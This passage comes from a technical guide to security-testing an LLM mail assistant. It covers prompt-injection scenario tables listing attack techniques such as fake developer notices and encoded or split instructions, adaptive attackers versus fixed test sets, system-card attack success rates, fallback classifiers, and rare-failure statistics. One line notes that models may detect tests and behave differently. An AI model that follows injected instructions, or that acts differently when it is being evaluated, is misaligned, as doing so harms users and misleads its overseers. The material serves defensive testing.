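The largest model in that study was Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, which is small and old by late-2026 standards. Larger models are harder to measure, however. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal values for 8,000 queries. They could tell jailbreaks from normal queries with 93.61% accuracy using the pattern of active neurons, so the activations do contain security information. But detecting known kinds of attack doesn't show how many tests are enough. A company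 that rents its language model also can't take these measurements, because it can't see the neurons.

Even a better criterion might miss gaps in what the model has learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the tests share the training data's biases. If a model never learned to recognise some kind of input, it may have no corresponding neuron for a coverage tool to report as unused.

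### Covering scenarios instead

Testers can instead count the situations in which they have tried the system, which requires no access to its weights. Kim and colleagues describe an automated method that uses a second network to extract features from the inputs, then counts which combinations the tests include. For the mail assistant, people can choose the features themselves. Suppose the assistant has gained new tools, and the team picks five features with five values each.

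| | Where the attacker's text is | User's task | Tool the attacker wants | Language | Attack technique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Message body | Summarise unread mail | Send mail | English | Plain instruction |
| 1 | Subject line | Reply to a message | Search the mailbox | German | Fake notice from the developer |
| 2 | Attachment | Find an old invoice | Delete mail | Arabic | Encoded text |
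| 3 | Text hidden by formatting | Translate a message | Change a forwarding rule | Hindi | Instruction split between two places |
| 4 | Older message quoted in a reply | List this week's deadlines | Add a calendar entry | Swahili | Appeal to urgency |

There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. At half a minute each, a computer could run them all once in about 26 hours, but a person or another model would have to write a believable attack for each combination, and each attack would need several runs.

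Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors appears together in at least one test. There are 10 ways to choose two factors and 25 pairs of values for each, which makes 250 pairs. One test contains 10 pairs, so the team needs at least 25 tests. Exactly 25 are enough. Let $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 4, and choose the five values by

$$(a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b),$$

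subtracting 5 until each number is below 5. With $a = 2$ and $b = 4$ this gives 2, 4, 1, 0, 4. In that test, an attachment in English urgently asks the assistant to search the mailbox while the user wants a list of this week's deadlines. The method works because 5 is prime: any two of the five numbers determine $a$ and $b$, so each pair of values appears exactly once. If a combination makes no sense in practice, the team has to replace that test and make sure that its other pairs still appear somewhere.

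The 25 tests contain only 250 of the 1,250 possible combinations of three values, or 20%. For example, they include encoded Hindi text in a message body, encoded Arabic text in an attachment and a fake developer notice in Hindi in an attachment, but no encoded Hindi text in an attachment. Pairwise testing became popular because most failures in conventional software depend on only one or two settings. A language model processes the whole prompt together, so testers shouldn't assume the same of it and should add combinations of three or more where a failure would do the most harm.

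Running all 3,125 combinations would not guarantee how the model handles other inputs. Each combination describes countless possible emails, and the team has tried perhaps one. Two people in the same row of the permission table get the same treatment, but two German attachments with a plain instruction may not, because one extra word can change a model's answer. An attacker can also use a sixth technique that the team did not include. Adding it would raise the number of combinations to 3,750, but the team would already have reported 100% coverage.

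The table is still useful for finding gaps. If all the tests so far are in English, the table makes that obvious, and a team can add tests in other languages the same day. A report should name the factors and values that the team covered, because readers can't interpret "100% scenario coverage" without them.

### Where fuzzing works unchanged

Testers can fuzz the conventional code around a model in the usual way. FuzzingBrain reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of the vulnerabilities. Its later finds include a memory error in the configuration-file parser of OpenCV, a computer-vision library, and a flaw in a web-traffic decoder. A learned system depends on many such parsers and decoders. The mail parser and the model-file loader are obvious places to start.

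Testers can also fuzz the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Besides watching for crashes, they can convert random text to tokens and back, then check that the text is unchanged if the tokenizer is designed to preserve it. For security, it is more important to test text that imitates special tokens, which many models use to mark where the user's turn begins. If an email spells out such a marker, the tokenizer should encode it as ordinary text, not as the special token.

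Tests of the inference server, which accepts requests and runs the model on them, should include malformed requests, absurd lengths and connections that drop halfway. Testers can replace the large model with a tiny one that has random weights, so that each run takes milliseconds. Some server code may run only for large models, and a code coverage report will show which parts still need testing with the real model.

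The fuzzer can replace the language model and send generated tool calls directly to the tool interface, with missing fields, very long recipient lists or addresses that two parsers might read differently. A script then checks that no mail was sent without the user's approval in any run. This tests how the interface handles output that the model has never produced but that an attacker might get it to produce.

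## Attacking the component: fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Testers use a fuzzer to find any input that makes a program fail. They can also act as attackers with a particular goal, such as getting the mail assistant to send a user's inbox to a stranger. People usually call this penetration testing when the target is conventional code and red teaming when it is a model.

### How the two kinds of test work

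NIST's testing guide, by Scarfone and colleagues, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the tester and the owner agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the tester may attack, when, and how. During discovery, the mail assistant's tester would list the network services it exposes and the versions of its libraries, then look up known flaws in them. In the attack stage, the tester tries to exploit those flaws. After a success, the tester often returns to discovery, because a login on one server may reveal others.

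Red teaming a language model usually involves a shorter cycle of testing and revision. With an email assistant, for example, the tester chooses a forbidden result, writes an email containing an injected instruction, runs the assistant on it, reads the log and rewrites the email. The tester has less to discover because the attack arrives through the ordinary inbox.

| | Penetration test of code | Red teaming of a model |
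| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Find services, versions and known flaws | Learn how the model reacts to different wording |
| Access | Anything from a web address to the source code and several accounts | Anything from sending emails to holding the weights |
| Rules of engagement | Permitted machines, hours and methods | Attempts per scenario, results that count, safeguards switched on, the supplier's permission |
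| A finding | A flaw and the steps that reproduce it | An attack text and how often it works |
| What ends the test | The tester reaches the goal or the booked time runs out | The attempts or the money run out |

Access matters a great deal in both, so a report that gives a success rate without the access behind it is hard to use.

The practices differ most in the last two rows. If a penetration tester reads another user's mail through a missing permission check, the owner has to repair the check whether the attack works 90% or 100% of the time. A language model's output varies, and some rate of failure will probably remain whatever the owner does. An attack that succeeds once in a thousand attempts calls for a different decision from one that succeeds nine hundred times, so a red team that stops at its first success hasn't learned enough to guide that decision.

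### One practice or two

In the review of published red-team work that Sinha and colleagues draw on, none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported scanning, vulnerability analysis, or a pre-engagement stage, in which the team and the owner agree on goals and rules. The 69 papers on conventional red teams covered the stages of a red-team exercise better.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of conventional (cyber) red teaming. Their main argument is that attackers take the easiest route, whether that is through a model or through code, so a team that attacks only one of them isn't imitating a real attacker. They also think it would be quicker to extend existing practices, such as rules of engagement and coordinated disclosure of flaws, than to invent new ones. Cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and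 connected household devices.

Others think AI systems are fundamentally different from software. Some want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with their own rules. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Their view is supported by the many well-known weaknesses of models that have no fix. Sinha and colleagues accept that these weaknesses exist but reply that cybersecurity has unfixable flaws too. Their examples are Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace.

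The count of papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies rarely publish their penetration tests. Researchers who write about attacking models are mostly presenting a new attack, so they have little reason to describe a contract with a client. The stages missing from the papers may still happen in practice. The argument about routes still seems right for a system like the mail assistant, because a team that tested only the language model would have missed most of the steps in EchoLeak.

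A penetration tester who joins the team still has to learn to count attempts and report rates. They also have to give up replaying known attacks, even though that works well on conventional code.

### Why replaying known attacks misleads

Suppose the mail parser once overflowed when a subject line exceeded 256 bytes. The programmer adds a length check, and the tester sends the old attack again. If the attack fails, that is good evidence that other attacks through the same flaw will fail too, because the same check rejects a 300-byte subject line and a 3,000-byte one. Vulnerability scanners rely on this reasoning when they test for thousands of published flaws, and a negative result usually means that the flaw is absent. Even for code, the reasoning can fail when a repair covers too few cases, as Copilot's link filter did in EchoLeak.

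Repairs to learned components are often narrow in this way. Suppose a tester attacks the small spam formula with a fixed test set, a list of attacks written beforehand and replayed unchanged, and every message on it contains "prize" twice and several copies of "invoice". The makers respond by setting the weight for "invoice" to zero. Each message on the list now has $z = -0.97 + 2 \times 1.25 = 1.53$ and scores 0.82, so the filter catches them all and the attack success rate on the list is 0%.

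A spammer who notices that the old trick has stopped working will try other words. If "meeting" has a weight of −0.5, adding four copies lowers $z$ to −0.47 and the score to 0.38, so the message gets through. This spammer is an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence or to earlier results. The fixed list tested only whether the makers had dealt with one word.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) shows how much results for language models can differ between fixed tests and adaptive attacks. It examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including extra instructions in the prompt, additional training, and guard models, which screen another model's inputs or actions. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but those evaluations used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches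 that ignored the defence.

Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and put substantial resources into them. They used gradient descent (following the calculated effect of each change), reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding successes), random search, and human attackers. Their success rate exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences. They also ran a competition in which people attacked ten models and five defences. The competition applied a stricter standard for success than the automated tests did, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

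These results discredit the original evaluations more than the defences. A defence that stops only copied attacks may still be worth having, because many attackers reuse existing attacks. But its owner should not expect a near-zero attack success rate to last once an attacker studies the defence.

### A public competition as a source of attacks

One way to get better attacks is to pay outsiders to find them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a public competition in indirect prompt injection with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The competition held rounds in late 2025 and repeatedly through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection. Participants try to make AI agents do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

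Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, turned one competition's entries into a fixed test set. They removed duplicates and sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model with a forbidden behaviour, though some pairings had none. The set contains 2,679 attacks covering 41 behaviours in tool use, coding and computer use.

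The researchers published the testing software but withheld most of the attack texts, releasing only some that worked on models with public weights. Others can request an evaluation on the full set. Security researchers often publish a working attack on conventional code once a fix is available, because users who install the fix are protected. Models have no equivalent fix that would make an attack safe to publish, and developers could also train on a published list. However, withholding the attacks prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good.

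Competition attacks are also biased because participants tailor them to the models in the competition. Those models tend to do worse on the resulting test than models that were not included, so a table that mixes the two groups would make the models that were not included look safer. For this reason, Anthropic now leaves its targeted models out of its comparisons. This makes the comparisons fairer, but it also means that every Claude model in them is tested on attacks written for other models.

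### Three attackers, one set of models

A system card is a document in which a developer reports tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) allows an unusually direct comparison because it gives results for the same models against both a fixed test set and two versions of an automated attacker.

The fixed set came from Gray Swan's competitions in the first half of 2026. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked across many models, in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use (operating a computer through its screen). An attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.8% chance of at least one success against Opus 5, another Anthropic model, and a 1.0% chance against Fable 5.1. The lowest chance for another developer's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%, though some of those models may have had extra safeguards.

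The automated attacker is a Gray Swan tool called Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks.

| Model | Fixed set: chance of a success within 15 attempts | Earlier Shade: successful attempts | Earlier Shade: scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: successful attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios broken |
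| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% (July version of the set) | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

All these figures are for models run with thinking, a setting in which they write out their reasoning before acting, and without Anthropic's specific safeguards against prompt injection.

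The columns use different units. The 4.8% for Opus 5 is the chance of a success within 15 attempts across three kinds of task, while the 2.68% is the share of single attempts that succeeded on coding alone. So the earlier Shade did not do worse than the fixed list. If every attempt had an independent 2.68% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about a third of the time. That conversion is too simple because some scenarios were evidently much easier than others. At that rate, 200 attempts would almost certainly break any given scenario, but Shade broke only 27 of the 40.

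The comparison is closer for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic reports its fixed-set result for coding separately. The fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A single attempt by the earlier Shade succeeded 9.26% of the time, and a single attempt by the stronger version 56.87%. Someone who saw only the fixed-set result would think the risk was much lower.

The ranking of the models also changes. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed set, worse against the earlier Shade, and better again against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the Claude models in the July version of the fixed set, yet it resisted both Shade attackers best. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this, since Sonnet 5 did less well against Shade in computer use, where 2.25% of attempts succeeded. But the ranking also changed between two settings of the same model on the same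 task. Turning thinking off made Sonnet 5 slightly harder for the earlier Shade to attack in coding (0.15% instead of 0.3%) and about twice as easy for the stronger one (40.30% instead of 19.47%).

A success rate therefore describes a pairing of an attacker with a component. "Opus 5 has an attack success rate of 2.68%" is incomplete because it leaves out the attacker, much as "this lock takes four minutes to open" leaves out who is opening it. A tester should report the attacker, its version, its training data, and the number of attempts. The statistical uncertainty of such a rate is a later question, but no confidence interval around 2.68% would have indicated that the rate could reach 90.93%.

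### How realistic the strong attacker is

Anthropic calls the stronger test a "highly permissive threat model" and values it as a stress test. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Both points are fair, and the 90.93% does not measure the chance that an injected email works on a real user. But for the mail assistant, the assumption of many attempts is more realistic than it sounds. Anyone can open an account with the company, send themselves emails and see what the assistant does. An attacker could make two hundred attempts this way without alerting a victim, and the company would notice only if it monitored its customers' accounts for this. The attacker still has to guess what a victim will ask the assistant to do and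 what else is in the victim's inbox, so an attack that worked on the attacker's own inbox may fail on the victim's.

The test may understate how vulnerable the newer models are, because Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier models and did not retrain it for the ones in the table. An attacker trained directly on Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 might do better.

Anthropic also repeated the tests with its "probes", which inspect the result of each tool call and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Against the stronger Shade, the probes cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5 and from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1. The reduction for Sonnet 5 was much smaller, from 19.47% to 15.76%. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack barely changed, staying at 40 of 40 for Opus 5 and falling from 38 to 36 for Fable 5.1. The probes are therefore useful against an attacker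 who gets one or two attempts, but they mostly delay one who can practise, and the delay helps only if somebody is watching for attacks.

### A result of zero

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios when the model ran with the company's strongest safeguards. *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, an article on the news site The Decoder, said that, according to Anthropic, the model was nearly immune in the company's own software.

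The September card reports a repeat of the browser test with 110 scenarios, in which again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 with those safeguards on. Testers generated the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, then applied them to the newer ones, with ten attempts per attack. This makes the browser test much closer to a fixed set than to the Shade tests. The result shows that attacks people had developed on an older model did not get past the newer models and their safeguards. That is progress, since 31.5% of attempts had succeeded in July against the previous model, Opus 4.8, without safeguards. The test does not show whether an attacker who practised against those safeguards would also fail.

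Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets can give a "false sense of security", citing Nasr and colleagues. It has also retired an older set of fixed attacks because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished them. Models can score this high either because they have become secure or because the attacks have become stale.

The replacement set also changes. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts on 1,130 attacks. Less than six weeks later, it scored 4.8% on 1,804, most likely because the attacks were newer. Anyone comparing two models across reports should check that both faced the same version of the set.

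### Which model answered the request

The table's first two rows have a problem that isn't apparent from the model names. Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers that screen for dangerous requests in fields such as hacking and biology. When one blocks a request, an earlier model answers instead, which for hacking is Opus 4.8.

The classifier flagged many of the coding scenarios as hacking. In the test against the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8, the fallback model, gave 95% of the valid responses recorded as Fable 5.1's. The attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The fallback share was 99% for Fable 5, 57% for Opus 5 and zero for Sonnet 5. The rows for the two Fable models therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8, which had scored 7.03% under its own name in July.

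The change in Opus 5's result over the summer fits this explanation. In July, the earlier Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against it. In September, when Anthropic first included fallbacks in these tests, the success rate was 2.68%. The rate against Sonnet 5, which never fell back, went from 0.31% to 0.3%.

The results with the stronger Shade attacker were similar. About 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack, which implies that roughly 89% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 worked.

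The classifier didn't divide the requests between the models at random, so these results don't show that Fable 5.1 alone is close to immune. An injected instruction to steal a password looks like hacking, so the requests that reached Fable 5.1 may have contained the milder attacks. Finding out would require a run with the classifier switched off, and Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave it on. On the fixed set, where the fallback rate was 23%, attacks succeeded about equally rarely whichever model answered, with one success in 1,653 runs for the fallback model and four in 5,471 for Fable 5.1.

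A tester should decide which of these two questions to answer. Anthropic's choice to test the whole system, fallbacks included, is sensible because that is what users get. But the mix of models in the test has to resemble the mix in use. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A company that uses Fable for security work might see many fallbacks, but one that uses it for email might see few, and the 56.87% would then be of little use to it.

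The fallback is also a flaw that testing either model alone would not reveal. Anthropic added the classifier to prevent misuse, but in these coding scenarios it sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Testers of any system with a fallback should include attacks combined with content likely to trigger the fallback.

### Settings that were not what the label said

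Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled some earlier runs of the Claude 5 models as "without thinking" when the models had been thinking. The test program had left the thinking setting blank, which meant off until the default changed to on for newer models.

The correction changed the conclusion about whether thinking affects robustness. In July, Shade's computer-use attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of attempts with thinking and 0.39% supposedly without it, so the setting appeared not to matter. In September, the figures were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. The inclusion of fallbacks may account for some of the change, but the July comparison could not have shown an effect because both runs had used thinking.

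A tester of the mail parser can avoid this kind of error by recording the program's hash and its configuration file. Someone who rents a model has only a name, and the supplier can change the defaults, the safeguards or the model itself without changing that name. The next best thing is to log the model, settings and safeguard interventions that the service reports for each request. The testers would probably have caught the mistake in minutes if they had checked a few "without thinking" runs for reasoning text.

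Even a correct label goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model's system card has its own section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz covers in a review of the card (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A company that moves its mail assistant to the new model can reuse its old attacks as a first check, but it needs to let an attacker adapt to the new model before it relies on a measured rate.

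## Turning test runs into a statement about risk

If one malformed email crashes the mail parser, the parser has a flaw, even if a million other emails pass. The tester attaches that email to the report, and a programmer can reproduce the crash on another machine. A passing test shows only that this version of the parser handled one particular email, and the tester has to argue from the code that similar emails will take the same path.

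An injected email that fails against a language model on one run may succeed on the next, so passing once doesn't show that the model is safe even against that email. A single successful attack proves that the attack can work, but not how often. Testers therefore repeat each attack and report its success rate.

### Why the same test gives different results

Most of the variation is deliberate, since the harness usually draws each token at random. A tester who controls the software can repeat the draws by giving the random-number generator the same starting value, called a seed. But *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a seed cannot keep a web page unchanged, prevent a time-out or control how a supplier runs its servers.

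The servers matter because of rounding. Many models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, their sum, 0.0043, is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027.

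*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes running four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the server handles together), always choosing the most probable token. In one case, "have" was more probable than "know" on one setup, by 46.65% to 46.64%, but less probable on another, so the two answers differed from that word on. In the worst case, accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, or about three answers. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

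A company that rents its model can't choose the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes a post from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identifies changing server load as the main reason hosted models give varying results. The mail assistant's test results can therefore depend on how much other customers are using the supplier's servers. Thinking Machines Lab has published a fix, but according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), it slows the main calculations by about 20% and is tied to one kind of hardware.

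The table applies Hydari and Iqbal's list of sources of variation to the mail assistant.

| Source of variation | Example | What to fix or record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws | The model picks another token and then another tool | Sampling settings, and the seed if the service accepts one |
| Servers | Other customers' requests change the batch size | Hardware, number format and batch size, or at least the date and time on a rented service |
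| Model version | The supplier changes a default, or a fallback model answers | Exact version, settings, safeguards, and which model answered each request |
| Prompt | The search step retrieves different emails | The full prompt, as the model received it |
| Harness | A new version retries failed tool calls | Version or hash of the code, with its retry and time-out rules |
| Tools | The user's calendar has changed | A copy of the test mailbox and the tools' replies |

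Testers should hold test conditions constant where they can, but let the random draws vary. A fixed seed is useful for replaying a particular failure, but an attacker gets a new draw each time, and 100 runs with one seed may provide no more information than a single run. If the supplier changes the model during a test, the tester should report the results from before and after the change separately, because they measure different systems.

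### What a handful of successes can show

Suppose an attack has the same unknown probability $p$ of success on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never succeeds is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 against the stronger Shade attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that the model answered itself led to a successful attack. The upper bound on the attack success rate is therefore 3/2,826, or 0.11%. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were higher than 0.11%, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would have been less than 5%. Against the earlier Shade, the model answered only 369 requests itself, again with no successes, so the upper bound is 0.8%, nearly eight times as high.

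When there are a few successes, the tester can calculate a confidence interval for the success rate. Fable 5.1's computer-use test had two successes in 2,800 attempts, a rate of 0.07%, with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval of roughly 0.01% to 0.26%. Opus 5 had five successes in 2,800 attempts, or 0.18%, with an interval of 0.06% to 0.42%. The intervals overlap heavily, and Anthropic says the difference between the models is indistinguishable from noise.

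All of these bounds assume independent trials, which is doubtful here. Opus 5's five successes all came from one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the odds of that would have been about 1 in 38,000. Attempts within a scenario share a task and a setting, and often similar attack wording, so they tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker who repeats whatever worked earlier makes the trials even less independent.

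In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on, in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If these were 1,100 independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.27%. If the ten attempts in a scenario always turned out the same way, there were only 110 independent trials, and the bound is 2.7%. The right figure is somewhere in between, and it can't be estimated from a result with no successes. The 2,826 requests came from at most 40 scenarios, so on the same pessimistic assumption their bound rises from 0.11% to about 7%. They were also the requests that a classifier had let through, not a random sample.

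A report should give the number of scenarios as well as the number of attempts. A tester with runs to spare will usually learn more from new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

### Repeated attempts and uneven difficulty

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

On the fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0.4% for a single attempt. The formula predicts 3.9% for 10 attempts and 5.8% for 15, while Anthropic reports 3.6% and 4.8%. Rounding explains part of the gap, but the formula still predicts 5.1% for 15 attempts if the single-attempt rate is 0.35%, the lowest that rounds to 0.4%.

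The formula does much worse on the earlier Shade's coding attacks, because some scenarios were much easier to break than others. At the average success rate of 9.26% against Fable 5.1, the chance of 200 failures in a row is about 4 in a billion, yet Shade failed to break nine of the 40 scenarios.

The simplest pattern that fits both figures is a success rate of 12% in 31 scenarios and zero in the other nine. The real spread is surely less tidy, but the correct calculation is to apply the formula to each scenario's own rate $p_i$ and then average over the $m$ scenarios:

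$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

The number of scenarios an attacker can break is never more than the formula gives for the average rate, because extra attempts at an easy scenario are mostly wasted. The average therefore overstates this number, and it also understates the danger in the weakest scenarios.

The nine unbroken scenarios may not be safe either. An attack with a 0.5% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 200 times in a row, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, using three jailbreak methods on two models, and predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Predictions based on each request's observed success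 rate, which tre ​at a request that hasn't succeeded as one that never will, were wrong by 12.04 percentage points on average.

Their own method assumes that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share of requests broken within $n$ attempts, then for a larger number $N$,

$$1 - A_N \approx (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

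where the tester estimates $\alpha$ from the data. With $\alpha = 0.3$, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests still unbroken. This reduced the average error to 1.66 points. The models were small or old, but the reason for the slow decline is general: after the easy requests fall, the hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the same kind of curve for models that make repeated attempts at ordinary problems.

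Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A tester who compares attacks on one attempt each may choose the wrong one for a test with more attempts.

### From a rate to expected incidents

Suppose the mail assistant handles a million requests a day and one in 10,000 involves an email with an injected instruction, which makes 36,500 attacked requests a year. Multiplying that by the attack success rate gives the expected number of incidents a year. The rates below come from coding and computer-use tests, so they only illustrate the calculation.

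| Test result | Attack success rate per attempt | Expected incidents a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 successes in 2,800 | 0.07% (0.01% to 0.26%) | 26 (3 to 94) |
| 0 successes in 2,826 | At most 0.11% | At most 39 |

So even if the trials were independent and the test found no successful attacks, there could still be an incident every nine or ten days. The company should take the one-in-10,000 figure from its own mail logs, because it can't be measured by testing the model.

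The expected number of incidents also does not show how they are spread over time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, which produces one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, about 37% of days will have none. Injected emails are not independent because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same one to a thousand inboxes. An average of 26 incidents a year could mean a single incident every two weeks or a campaign that hits 260 users once a decade, and the company would need to prepare differently for each.

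Models can also detect that they are being tested, sometimes with no mention of it in their output, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

### Why an average does not limit an attacker

An average success rate depends on how often each input occurs. If $D(x)$ is the share of test emails that are email $x$, and $p(x)$ is the chance that $x$ succeeds, the test estimates

$$\bar p = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x),$$

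whereas an attacker who can find the best email gets $\max_x p(x)$. Suppose that out of a million possible emails, one always works and the rest never do. The average is one in a million, and a test of 2,826 emails chosen at random has a 99.7% chance of missing the one that works. An attacker who finds it succeeds every time.

The same is true of code. Random attachments would almost never trigger the flaw that depends on four particular bytes, but an attacker who knows the bytes can trigger it at will. For code, though, the tester may be able to work out the bytes from the source.

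Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the paraphrases more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries. For the most effective paraphrase, the estimate was 28%. The first figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but the team confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly. If paraphrasing without that aim can change the risk this much, the company can learn little from the average over a tester's own wordings about the risk from an attacker who searches for the most effective one.

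More runs from the same distribution only make the estimate of the average more precise. To put an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, the tester needs an argument that covers every input the attacker could choose.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Rare failures matter even when nobody is searching for them, because ordinary use involves an enormous number of requests. Angell and colleagues sent five openly available models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the team sampled 10,000 answers per request. Some of the increase may come from errors in judging the answers, since each extra answer is another chance for a harmless one to be marked harmful.

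Sampling this heavily takes many runs, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from fewer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across queries. They measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer to each query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line between $\log(1/n)$ and $-\log(-\log p_n)$, where one query in $n$ has a probability above $p_n$.

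For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks $-\log p_n$ by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore expect failures at full scale even if nothing went wrong in the test.

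Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that queries in real use would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks can make such failures much more common.

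Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a single query produces a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

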